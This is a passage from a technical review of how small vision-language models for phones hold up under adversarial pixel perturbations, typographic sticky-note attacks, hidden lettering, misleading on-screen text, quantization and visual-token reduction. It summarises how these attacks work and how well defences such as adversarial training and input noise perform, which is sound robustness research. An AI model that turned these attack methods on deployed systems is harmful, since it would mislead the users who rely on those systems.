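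The judge, a small language model called Granite-4.0-micro, is also a weak point. In the untargeted test, it judged whether two sentences described a different main idea, object or action. Two accurate descriptions of the same busy street can differ that much. Zini and colleagues report no control in which the judge compared descriptions of an unaltered photo and of the same photo with random noise, so readers can't tell how many of the successes were false alarms.

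They call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" because targeted attacks on it rarely succeeded, but there is reason to doubt its robustness. A perturbation limit of 0.20 allows every change that a limit of 0.05 does and many more, so an attack that works properly should succeed more often at the higher limit, and on Phi it didn't. The attack may have targeted vectors other than those Phi's backbone uses, which would look like robustness in the results. A success rate of 2 percent could even come from chance matches between descriptions.

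These results don't show whether small models are easier to fool than large ones, because the study included no large model. The largest of the four, the 7.8-billion-parameter FastVLM, was one of the two most vulnerable to untargeted attacks, but size may not be the reason, since the models also differ in encoder, training and developer.

### An attack that fooled larger models more often

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison by size. They also tested an attacker who had no open encoder to work from and could see only the target model's written replies. The attacker makes a random change to the image, asks the model which of the two versions is less likely to show, for example, a fish, and keeps the change if the model picks the new version. The attack succeeds if the model eventually denies that the picture contains a fish. Changes to the image were limited to 32/255, and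 the attacker could ask up to 1,000 questions per image.

This attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5.3 percent of the images, the 7B version on 21.0 percent and the 72B version on 47.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to it because they are better at comparing two images and so give the attacker more useful feedback. The 3B model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two, so its replies gave no information about which change had helped and the search made no progress.

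The 3B model's low rate therefore results from its poor comparisons and is weak evidence of how well its vision resists perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' baseline shows this by repeating the attack with access to log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word, which reveal small shifts in confidence even if the reply stays the same. The table gives attack success rates in percent for both versions of the attack and for the images made on CLIP encoders.

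| Model | Written replies only | Log-probabilities | Images made on CLIP encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 93.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 96.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3 | 45.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1 | 10.5 | 63.2 |

When the attacker could read log-probabilities, the 72B model was the hardest of the three Qwen models to fool. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its log-probabilities, so 93.0 percent is the more relevant figure for a phone model with a published counterpart.

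The other families don't show a clear effect of size either. The two Llama models differed by one image when the attacker could see only written replies. Claude Haiku 3.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, was fooled more often (45.6 percent) than Claude Opus 4 (26.3 percent). Oddly, log-probabilities made the attack on the 90B Llama model less successful, although they give an attacker more information than written replies. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that log-probabilities raised success on every model they tested.

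Two other studies found larger drops or shifts in the larger model, but neither shows that size was the cause. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes altering an image's mix of coarse and fine detail to change a model's judgment of whether the image was authentic. The average shift was about 1.1 for a BLIP-2 model with 6.7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 2.7 billion. The paper suggests, only as a suspicion, that a larger model's richer set of features gives a perturbation more ways to reach a different valid output.

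Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA's accuracy fell more under attack, especially when the limit on pixel changes was high, but LLaVA was also more accurate on clean images, so its accuracy had further to fall.

### Training an encoder to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the perturbation that hurts the model most and then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway:

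min over *θ* of the average of max over |*δ*| ≤ ε of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* measures the error. The inner search makes training slow, but the finished encoder is no larger and takes no longer to run, so the method is in principle suitable for phones.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, fitted LLaVA-1.5-7B with several such encoders. They attacked each version through the whole model, using 500 images per dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over four sets of questions about photos, and separately for TextVQA, the set that asks about text in the scene. "Attacked" refers to their strongest attack at a limit of 8/255.

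| Encoder | Training | Average, clean | Average, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 54.6 | 0 | 42.9 | 0 |
| FARE | CLIP, adversarially retrained but kept close to the original | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | adversarial, on ImageNet without captions | 36.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | adversarial, on web images with captions | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 | 16.4 |

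In the tests by Malik and colleagues, the model with the ordinary encoder got nothing right under attack, at a lower perturbation limit than any that Zini and colleagues used. Malik and colleagues scored answers against reference answers, so their result also makes it less likely that the high success rates of untargeted attacks on the four small models were mostly errors by the judge.

Targeted attacks on the ordinary encoder succeeded almost every time with perturbations of 4/255, but Malik and colleagues tried only 25 photos with three target captions each. They ran the attack through the whole model for far longer than Zini and colleagues did, so the 2 to 41 percent on the small models may understate what a longer attack could achieve.

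AdvXLCLIP-L, the best robust encoder in the table, has the same capacity as the ordinary one. It lowers clean accuracy by less than 3 points on average but still loses half its accuracy under attack. FARE lowers clean accuracy by 6 points on average and by 12 on TextVQA, which is a large loss for an app that reads labels and receipts.

Findings in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may explain the loss on text. The researchers replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one after another with those of FARE and measured accuracy under attack on a set of object photos. Replacing only the layer that first processes the pixels raised accuracy from 0 to 55.0 percent. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7 percent, and the remaining layers added little. The new first layer weakened fine detail, where much of a perturbation lies. Small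 print is also made of fine detail, so the same filtering may remove some of the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Nie and colleagues did not test this on text.

The later layers reduced clean accuracy on unfamiliar images the most, because the training had fitted them too closely to ImageNet. Nie and colleagues therefore keep the encoder's original parameters unchanged and change only how it handles its input and first block. Across 16 image classification benchmarks, they report 10.8 percent higher clean accuracy than FARE and 4.4 percent higher accuracy under attack, with far fewer training images.

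Malik and colleagues retrained the projector and the language model to work with the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, so a phone maker can't expect the same results from swapping a robust encoder into a finished model. When they applied adversarial training to a model with an ordinary encoder, clean accuracy fell from 54.5 to 36.5 percent and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9 to 30.2 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

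Adding random noise to every image before the encoder processes it is a defence that needs less computation. It raised the ordinary model's accuracy under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models and barely affected clean accuracy. An attack relies on a precise combination of pixel changes, which the noise disrupts. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the vectors of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means identical directions.

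The defence still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and prepared for it, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't hold against an attacker who has full knowledge and adapts to it. Noise would be easy to add on a phone, though they tested it only on a 7B model. Saxena and colleagues found that strong grain lowers accuracy, so a developer would need to check that the noise is mild enough for the model to read small print.

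### How encoders come to prefer words

A typographic attack requires no calculation, only a word on a sticky note.

CLIP-style encoders learn by matching images with captions from the web. If a photo shows a shop sign, the caption often repeats the words on it, so reading the sign is an easy way to find the match. Nothing in this training requires the encoder to represent a written word differently from the object it names, so it may well represent a mug labelled "taxi" as something close to a taxi.

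Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced the preference to specific parts of the encoder. (This is a different team from the one that tested distracting hints.) Each layer of an encoder contains attention heads, components that determine which squares of the image contribute to each vector. The team added words at known positions to 1,280 images and searched only the last fifth of the layers for heads that drew mainly on the squares containing letters.

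The researchers then reduced the influence of those heads and tested the encoder on photos of objects with misleading labels. In one CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14, about 15 heads accounted for most of the effect. Adjusting them raised the share of correctly named objects from 53.4 to 76.2 percent and lowered the share of answers that followed the label from 42.0 to 14.4 percent. Accuracy on clean photos fell by less than one point. The other four encoders also improved on the mislabeled photos, by 12 to 14 points for the two smallest and 15 to 19 for the other two. Since the researchers changed only these heads, the result is good evidence that the heads help cause the errors.

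### Handwritten notes beside real objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built *SCAM*, the largest set of real photos of this kind. Nine people with nine different smartphones took 1,162 photos of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers made a clean copy of every photo by covering the writing with the colour of the note.

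They first tested 99 encoders without a language backbone, by checking whether the encoded photo was closer to the name of the object or to the word on the note. The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points. Encoder size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. The same architecture, ViT-B/16, scored between 68 and 92 percent on the photos with notes, depending on which collection of web images it had learned from. Some of the resistance may come from encoders having barely learned to read, which would also make them of little use for receipts.

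Encoders that divide the image into smaller squares were generally easier to mislead, possibly because smaller squares preserve more of the handwriting. Among models trained on the same data, ViT-B/32, which uses squares 32 pixels wide, scored 74.7 percent, while ViT-B/16, which uses squares 16 pixels wide, scored 69.2 percent. Larger notes also caused more errors.

Complete vision-language models had to choose which of two options the photo showed, the object or the word on the note. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent.

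| Model | Note covered | Note visible | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
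| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language backbone reduces the problem. In both open families, the largest model made less than half as many errors as the smallest. But only those largest models, with 27 and 34 billion parameters, did much better, and no phone can run them. Among the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B did 6 points worse than the 4B model, a difference that chance would not easily explain in 1,162 photos, and LLaVA's 7B and 13B models scored about the same.

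The Gemma comparison is the more informative of the two because its sizes share a vision encoder. The 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) has a backbone from a different developer than the smaller versions, so its advantage may have little to do with size. The 90B Llama model did worse than LLaVA 34B, so a large backbone is not enough on its own.

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller models inherit the weakness from their encoders. All the LLaVA models they tested use an OpenAI encoder that scored only 33.9 percent by itself. But in a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a less vulnerable one, while keeping the backbone and training the same, brought no clear improvement and lowered overall performance.

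The test exaggerates the danger in one way, because it allows only two answers and one of them is the word on the note. A phone user would usually ask an open question, and a model could then reply that the picture shows a clock with a note saying "taxi". However, Gemma 3 4B is the only model in the table known to be about the size a phone can run, and the results don't show how a 2B model would do.

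### What newer models add

Liu and colleagues tested more recent models on RIO-Bench, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions about photos that contain misleading text. To answer correctly, the model has to ignore the text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three levels of difficulty, before and after the researchers switched off the text-focused heads in each encoder.

| Model | Unmodified | Text-focused heads off |
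|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2 | 49.8 |

Larger models didn't consistently do better here either. The 14B InternVL model did worse than the 8B one, and Qwen3-VL-30B, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, did worse than Qwen3-VL-8B. These are scores under attack, not accuracy drops, so they also reflect how hard the questions are for each model. The results are compatible with those on SCAM, because no model in this table has a dense backbone as large as those that did well there.

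Switching off the heads gained at most 1.7 points, compared with 12 or more for the encoders alone. The intervention was cruder than the one used on the encoders and may have missed some of the heads responsible. Alternatively, the backbone may often read the misleading word correctly from the visual tokens and then give it too much weight. Changes to the encoder can't fix that without making the model worse at reading.

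Even the newest server models can miss text that people read easily. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which thin outlines spell one phrase and soft shading in the same place spells another. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten volunteers read the shaded phrase in 96.3 percent of the images. Six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the outlined phrase in 80 to 100 percent, but none read the shaded phrase in more than 1 percent. When told that there were two phrases, some models reported a second one, but it was usually unrelated to the shaded text.

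When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared. The models then read the shaded phrase in 94 to 100 percent of the images and never read the outlined one.

This matters for phones because their software often shrinks a photo before the encoder processes it. A model could therefore read one phrase from a file in an app that keeps the full resolution and a different phrase from the same file in an app that saves memory. The user might see both phrases, or only the one the model missed. It is unknown how often this would happen with real watermarks and stamps, because İncidelen and colleagues used a single lettering style in all their images and tested no phone-sized model.

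### Misleading words on a phone's screen

A screenshot is harder to protect than a photo of an object because the assistant has to read the text to be useful. The screen may combine text from the phone, an app, an advertiser and a stranger who has just sent a message. Suppose a user asks whether a parcel has arrived. The courier's app shows "in transit", and a banner above it reads "Your parcel has been delivered". The assistant can't answer if it ignores all text, so it has to work out which words come from the courier.

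*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) describes text in images as a growing threat to agents that operate browsers and computers, and notes that vulnerability varies widely between models. SCAM and RIO-Bench don't directly measure the threat to agents, because the text in their images is irrelevant to the question and a model can score well by ignoring it.

Small models may do worse than large ones on screens. To judge who wrote a line of text, a model often has to work out where the line is and what it belongs to, and small models are much weaker at such spatial questions. But distracting hints typed into the prompt did not consistently hurt small models more. Neither pattern necessarily carries over to words on a screen.

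### Why a larger backbone helps more with words

A pixel perturbation changes the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. If the encoder turns a photo of a jar of nut spread into the vectors for a jar of jam, a better language model will still describe jam, though more fluently. Malik and colleagues' experiment with noise supports this account, because the answers recovered when the noise brought the encoder's vectors closer to the originals, with no change to the language model.

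A sticky note with the word "taxi" on it leaves the clock in view. Unless the encoder has completely merged the object and the word, the visual tokens contain evidence of both, and the backbone can use the question and its knowledge of the world to choose between them. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger backbones also did better on general reading tests, so the large models probably resist the notes by interpreting them correctly rather than by overlooking them.

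This difference matters to developers who plan to send doubtful images from the phone to a larger model on a server. The larger model would probably catch many of the misleading notes that fool a 4B model. It would help much less with a perturbed file if both models used the same encoder, because both could then give the same wrong answer. Apple's 2025 phone and server models had encoders of different sizes, which makes a shared error less likely. It could still happen, because perturbed images made using CLIP encoders also worked well against other models.

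## What quantization and fewer visual tokens change

To fit a model onto a phone, developers quantize it (store its parameters in fewer bits), and many also reduce the number of visual tokens. In most tests, either change lowers the average score by only a point or two. But it can alter a tenth or even a fifth of the answers. The average falls so little because some answers improve while others get worse.

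### Storing a parameter in 4 bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. The values are evenly spaced, and the distance between neighboring values is called the scale.

Suppose four parameters are 0.30, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.35, and the software stores each as a whole number from −7 to 7. It divides the largest absolute value, 0.35, by 7 to get a scale of 0.05. It then divides each parameter by the scale, rounds the results and stores 6, −2, 1 and −7. When the model runs, the chip multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.35, which are close to the original values.

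Adding a fifth parameter, 2.10, raises the scale to 0.30. The first four parameters then become 0.30, 0, 0 and −0.30, so one large value causes two small ones to be rounded to zero.

To limit this damage, software gives each small group of parameters its own scale. *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models with Quantization-Aware Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a typical setup with groups of 128 parameters. If each scale is 16 bits, the scales add an eighth of a bit per parameter, or about 47 megabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters.

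### Why images make some layers sensitive

Each layer multiplies its parameters by the values it receives, so large inputs magnify rounding errors. An error of 0.02 in a parameter changes the result by 0.01 if the input is 0.5, but by 1.0 if the input is 50. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) points out that image and text inputs can have very different ranges. The same rounding may therefore badly affect how a layer handles a photo while barely affecting how it handles words.

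Many quantization methods multiply some parameters by a factor before rounding and divide the matching inputs by the same factor. This wouldn't change the result without rounding, but with rounding it can shrink the errors that matter most. A layer normally has one set of factors, which has to suit both image and text.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization*, tested which layers are sensitive to quantization. They quantized one part of one layer at a time (its parameters, image inputs or text inputs) and checked how well the model still predicted the captions of 64 photos. In InternVL2-8B, the effect varied widely between layers, and quantizing some parts improved the predictions. With so few photos, some of those improvements could be due to chance.

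Quantization reduced accuracy more on chart questions than on science questions in a test by Kang and colleagues. When they stored the parameters of LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 3 bits with simple rounding, its accuracy fell from 80.0 to 68.9 percent on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but only from 95.8 to 94.6 percent on ScienceQA. Their own method raised the ChartQA score to 77.2 percent.

The vision encoder may need more bits than the backbone. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that four small image classifiers, built like typical vision encoders, lost about 12 to 17 percent in accuracy at 4 bits but held up fairly well at 6 and 8. For an encoder with 400 million parameters, like Liquid AI's, going from 4 to 8 bits adds only 0.2 gigabytes of memory. But the extra bits don't always help. Saha and colleagues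 found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions stayed at about 86 percent with an 8-bit encoder.

### Rounding after training or during it

The methods above are forms of post-training quantization, which rounds the parameters of a finished model and needs only a small set of examples and no further training. Quantization-aware training rounds the parameters during each training step, measures the rounded model's error, and adjusts the unrounded parameters to reduce it. This can find values that still work after rounding, but it requires suitable data and much more computation.

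Apple says it used quantization-aware training to compress its AFM 3 models, but gives neither the number of bits nor the scores before and after compression. Its 2025 phone model used this kind of training at 2 bits, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Studies of post-training quantization may therefore overstate how much Apple's models lose when compressed.

*Right On Q* (2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-1.7B, a text model. The table gives average percentage scores on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The unquantized model scored 67.6.

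| Method | When it rounds | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | after training | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| AutoRound | after training | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| EfficientQAT | during training | 44.8 | 24.9 |
| OnQ, the paper's own method | during training | 60.8 | 45.2 |

At 3 bits, AutoRound beat EfficientQAT, so rounding during training isn't always better. At 2 bits, both methods that round during training did much better than the other two, but even OnQ lost 22 points. Its losses were largest on hard problems, with accuracy falling from 90.6 to 79.1 percent on school mathematics and from 41.9 to 10.4 percent on competition problems. One would expect this pattern if rounding makes each step of a solution slightly less reliable.

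### Stable averages, changed answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, checked whether compressed models still gave the same answers as the originals. They defined two measures, both as shares of all questions:

- The divergence ratio is the share of questions on which the compressed model's answer differs from the original model's.
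- The negative divergence ratio is the share on which the original model was right and the compressed model is wrong.

Suppose a model reads the total correctly on 60 of 100 receipts, and a 4-bit version does so on 59. The accuracy drop is one point. But the 4-bit version may have got six receipts wrong that the original read correctly, got five right that the original misread, and replaced one wrong total with another on eight more. The divergence ratio is then 19 percent and the negative divergence ratio 6 percent. With simple right-or-wrong scoring,

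accuracy drop = negative divergence ratio − share of answers that changed from wrong to right.

The table gives Sun and colleagues' averages over ten benchmarks. AWQ and GPTQ are widely used post-training quantization methods. The paper lists the small Qwen2-VL model as 3B, although the small model in that family is usually called 2B.

| Model | Quantization | Accuracy drop (points) | Answers changed (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
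|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4-bit, AWQ | 0.9 | 19.2 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 1.5 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8-bit | 0.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit, AWQ | 0.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 0.1 | 12.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, small | 4-bit, AWQ | 2.6 | 21.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, small | 4-bit, GPTQ | 2.8 | 19.9 | 6.6 |

For up to 6.5 percent of all questions, the answer changed from right to wrong, which is nearly a third of the answers that changed. The paper's abstract understates the problem by describing the 6.5 percent as a share "of these changes".

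Some of the other changes may be harmless differences in wording. On TextVQA, 4-bit AWQ changed 45 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers, yet its accuracy rose by 2 points. Some averages also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. When quantized, the small Qwen2-VL model lost 21 points on questions that need outside knowledge and gained 10 on ScienceQA. Quantization is unlikely to have added scientific knowledge, so the model may have gained on ScienceQA by following the expected answer format more often.

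GPTQ reportedly changed 35 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's answers on GQA when the photos were clean but only 14 percent when they were damaged. The 35 percent figure looks like an error. Without GQA, the average share of the model's answers that GPTQ changed would be about 10 percent, the same as for AWQ.

Quantization usually changed more answers when the photos were damaged. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photos, quantizing Qwen2.5-VL to 4 bits with AWQ changed 8.6 percent of its answers on the original inputs, 13.6 percent when Sun and colleagues damaged the images, and 17.6 percent when they altered the questions, for example with typos. A developer who compares the original and quantized models only on clean photos and unaltered questions would therefore underestimate how often their answers differ.

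### Do newer tests find the same?

Quantizing LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, changed far fewer answers in a 2026 test by Saha and colleagues than in an earlier test by Sun and colleagues. Both used POPE, a benchmark of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. Saha and colleagues' 4-bit version changed 265 answers, or 2.9 percent. Sun and colleagues found changes of 7.4 percent with the quantization method AWQ and 8.5 percent with another, GPTQ. The number of changed answers evidently depends on more than the number of bits, and the rounding method is a likely cause of the difference.

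Saha and colleagues also compared the scores behind the answers, because a model can still answer "yes" after compression even though its preference for "yes" over "no" has shrunk. They replaced every visual token with the same average token, which removed the content of the photo, and recorded how the gap between the two scores changed. They then measured how far compression moved the gap in the same direction. On average, 4-bit storage moved it 7.6 percent as far as removing the photo's content did, and 8-bit storage moved it 0.9 percent as far. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure for 4-bit storage was only 1.4 percent.

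This doesn't prove that the compressed model relies less on the photo, because the shift was no longer consistently in that direction when Saha and colleagues used a plain grey image for comparison instead of average tokens.

Most of the evidence on newer models consists of average scores. *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares five methods on Qwen3-VL-32B with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit inputs to each layer. The quantized models kept between 96.0 and 99.9 percent of the original score over eight benchmarks. With 6-bit inputs, the model kept 93 percent under one method but only 43 percent under another.

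The paper's own method gave the best result at 8 bits. Kang and colleagues' method, whose code is named BFQ, kept 96.1 percent, about the same as two methods it had beaten in their own tests. Small differences between quantization methods may therefore be unreliable when the comparison comes from the inventor of one of them.

Small models may lose more than large ones. In *SAVIOR* (2026), 4-bit storage lowered the share of document text recovered by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 3.0 points for the 3B version. Both models had been further trained on documents. The small Qwen2-VL model in Sun and colleagues' study also lost more than the two 7B models in the table. Neither result covers a model as new as Gemma 4.

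### Can lower precision improve calibration?

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, 2025) applied 16 quantization methods to 10 models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text. In nearly 40 percent of 20,160 evaluations at 8 bits, the quantized model was better calibrated than the original. Both calibration and accuracy improved in 8.5 percent. These figures don't cover 4-bit storage.

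Post-training quantization of the part that processes text roughly doubled the calibration error, while quantization-aware training reduced it by 5 percent overall. Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated after quantization, while those trained on noisy web data usually became worse.

Bouguerra and colleagues also readjusted a single number that controls how confident each quantized model is. The fully quantized models then had an average calibration error of 1.1 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the originals. But they didn't readjust the originals, so this comparison can't show that quantization caused the improvement.

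Their explanation is that rounding drowns out weak, detailed patterns and makes the model rely on broad ones. That would help with noisy images but could make small print harder to read.

None of these models generates text, which is a good reason not to apply the result to a phone assistant. A CLIP-type model compares an image with a fixed list of labels, and one number can correct its confidence in all of them. A vision-language model generates text one word at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, so one number is less likely to be enough. Bouguerra and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of model.

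Results are mixed for models that generate text. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reliability peaked at 4 bits in text-only models. But *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a small test of the phone-sized Qwen2-VL-2B in which 4-bit storage made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong, though accuracy hardly changed.

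### How dropping visual tokens saves time

Encoders often produce 576 or 729 visual tokens per image, according to *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026). With 576 visual tokens and a 64-token question, the language backbone processes 640 tokens. Keeping only 192 of the visual tokens reduces the total to 256, or 40 percent of that. Much of the computation in each layer falls in proportion, and the step that compares tokens with one another falls to about 16 percent. The KV cache also shrinks to 40 percent.

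Using fewer visual tokens mainly shortens the wait for the first word. Later words arrive only slightly faster, because the chip still has to fetch all the active parameters for each one.

Some methods score the tokens and drop those that seem least useful, either for the image as a whole or for the question. Others merge similar tokens into one. This loses almost nothing when the tokens cover blue sky, but merging two printed digits can produce a vector that represents neither digit. Small print, dense charts and small objects are most at risk because a single token may hold the only evidence for the answer.

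*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that the scoring in several pruning methods tends to favor tokens from the bottom of the image or from blank padding around it. On a photographed receipt, such a method might keep part of the blank border and drop the name of the shop.

Sun and colleagues tested five token-reduction methods. The table shows the methods' average effect on LLaVA-NeXT, calculated from Sun and colleagues' results.

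| Benchmark | What it asks | Accuracy drop (points) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | text in everyday photos | 1.9 | 19.5 |
| GQA | general questions about photos | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| AI2D | diagrams | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Accuracy fell most on reading text, as expected, but only slightly more than on general questions. On the older LLaVA-1.5, most methods lowered accuracy more on GQA than on TextVQA. That model works at a lower resolution, so much of the small print may have been illegible before any tokens were dropped. None of the ten benchmarks specifically tests dense charts or small objects, so the risk for those images is still a prediction based on how the methods work.

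A good average score after heavy token reduction can also mean that the test was too easy. In *HAP* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B kept only 20 percent of its visual tokens and still reached 102 percent of its original score, so the questions probably didn't depend on small details.

These results may not apply to phone models, many of which already merge neighbouring vectors in the projector. Sun and colleagues left the Qwen models out of this part of their study for that reason. Dropping more tokens from such a model is riskier because fewer of the remaining tokens are redundant.

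### Damaged and doctored images

*HAP* also tested token reduction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using Saxena and colleagues' collection of damaged images and a set of long conversations. Overall, the reduced model scored about 3 percent below the full one. Sun and colleagues found that damaged photos made answers less stable under token reduction too. With the merging method VisionZip, the share of LLaVA-NeXT's answers that changed on VQAv2 rose from 12.3 to 16.3 percent. The reported increase for another method, HiRED, is far larger on GQA, but the paper lists identical accuracy for damaged images and altered questions, which suggests a copying error.

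Quantization may also make a model more sensitive to blur, though the one direct comparison, in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found a difference of only 3 points on 100 questions.

Token reduction gives attackers another target. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes attacks designed to make a model fail only when it compresses its visual tokens. The attacker needs access to the encoder but doesn't have to know which compression method the app uses. A developer who tested such an image without compression could see a correct answer and miss the problem.

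Dropping the right tokens may instead make a model safer. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed visual tokens whose vectors were unlike those the language backbone normally receives from text. They report fewer invented details and better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. They chose which tokens to remove for safety, with the time saved as a side benefit, so their result is weak evidence about methods that choose tokens for speed.

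### Models with 1 to 3 bits per parameter

*Llama-Mobile* (2026) reports using quantization-aware training to compress the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision from about 22 gigabytes, at 16 bits per parameter, to 3.7 gigabytes, at 2.7 bits. Simply rounding a model to fewer than 3.5 bits per parameter significantly damages it, according to the paper. Even at 3.7 gigabytes, the model would take up much of a phone's memory.

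*SPEED-Q* (2025) shows a 2-bit version of InternVL2.5-1B giving accurate answers about everyday photos, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it is wrong. *Bi-VLM* (2025) stores each parameter of models with 7 to 11 billion parameters in about 1 bit and reports gains of 3 to 47 percent over other low-bit methods. If those methods perform very poorly, even a large gain can leave a model far below its original accuracy.

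The methods' own developers reported these results, which should be treated as claims until someone else reproduces them. The most useful test for a phone maker would compare models that use the same amount of memory. At 1.1 bits per parameter, a 7B model needs about 1 gigabyte, the same as a 2B model at 4 bits. The larger model is worth using only if it still answers better at the lower precision.

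## False premises, unanswerable questions and misplaced confidence

An accuracy score shows how often a model is wrong, but not which mistakes a user could catch. Users have the hardest time catching mistakes when a model confidently answers a question that can't be answered from the photo or that rests on a false assumption. Some small models do this far more often than larger ones, but the rate often varies as much between model families as between sizes.

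### One small model and one larger one

In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Mehmet Kaan Erol asked whether a very small model fails differently from a larger one, or just more often. Erol compared SmolVLM2-500M, a 0.5-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, with a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2 and captioned 2,000 photos of everyday scenes from COCO.

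The small model answered 47.8 percent of the VQAv2 questions correctly and the larger one 55.6 percent. On captions, the small model scored 92.2 percent and the larger one 91.0 percent, but a caption passed if it shared just one content word with the reference caption. If the reference mentioned a dog, any caption with the word "dog" passed, even if everything else in it was wrong, so these scores don't show that the captions were equally good.

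Erol then had GPT-4o sort 100 of each model's errors on each dataset into five categories. The table shows the number of errors in each category, calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | What went wrong | VQAv2, small | VQAv2, larger | COCO, small | COCO, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | missed a prominent object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | right object, wrong colour, action or other detail | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
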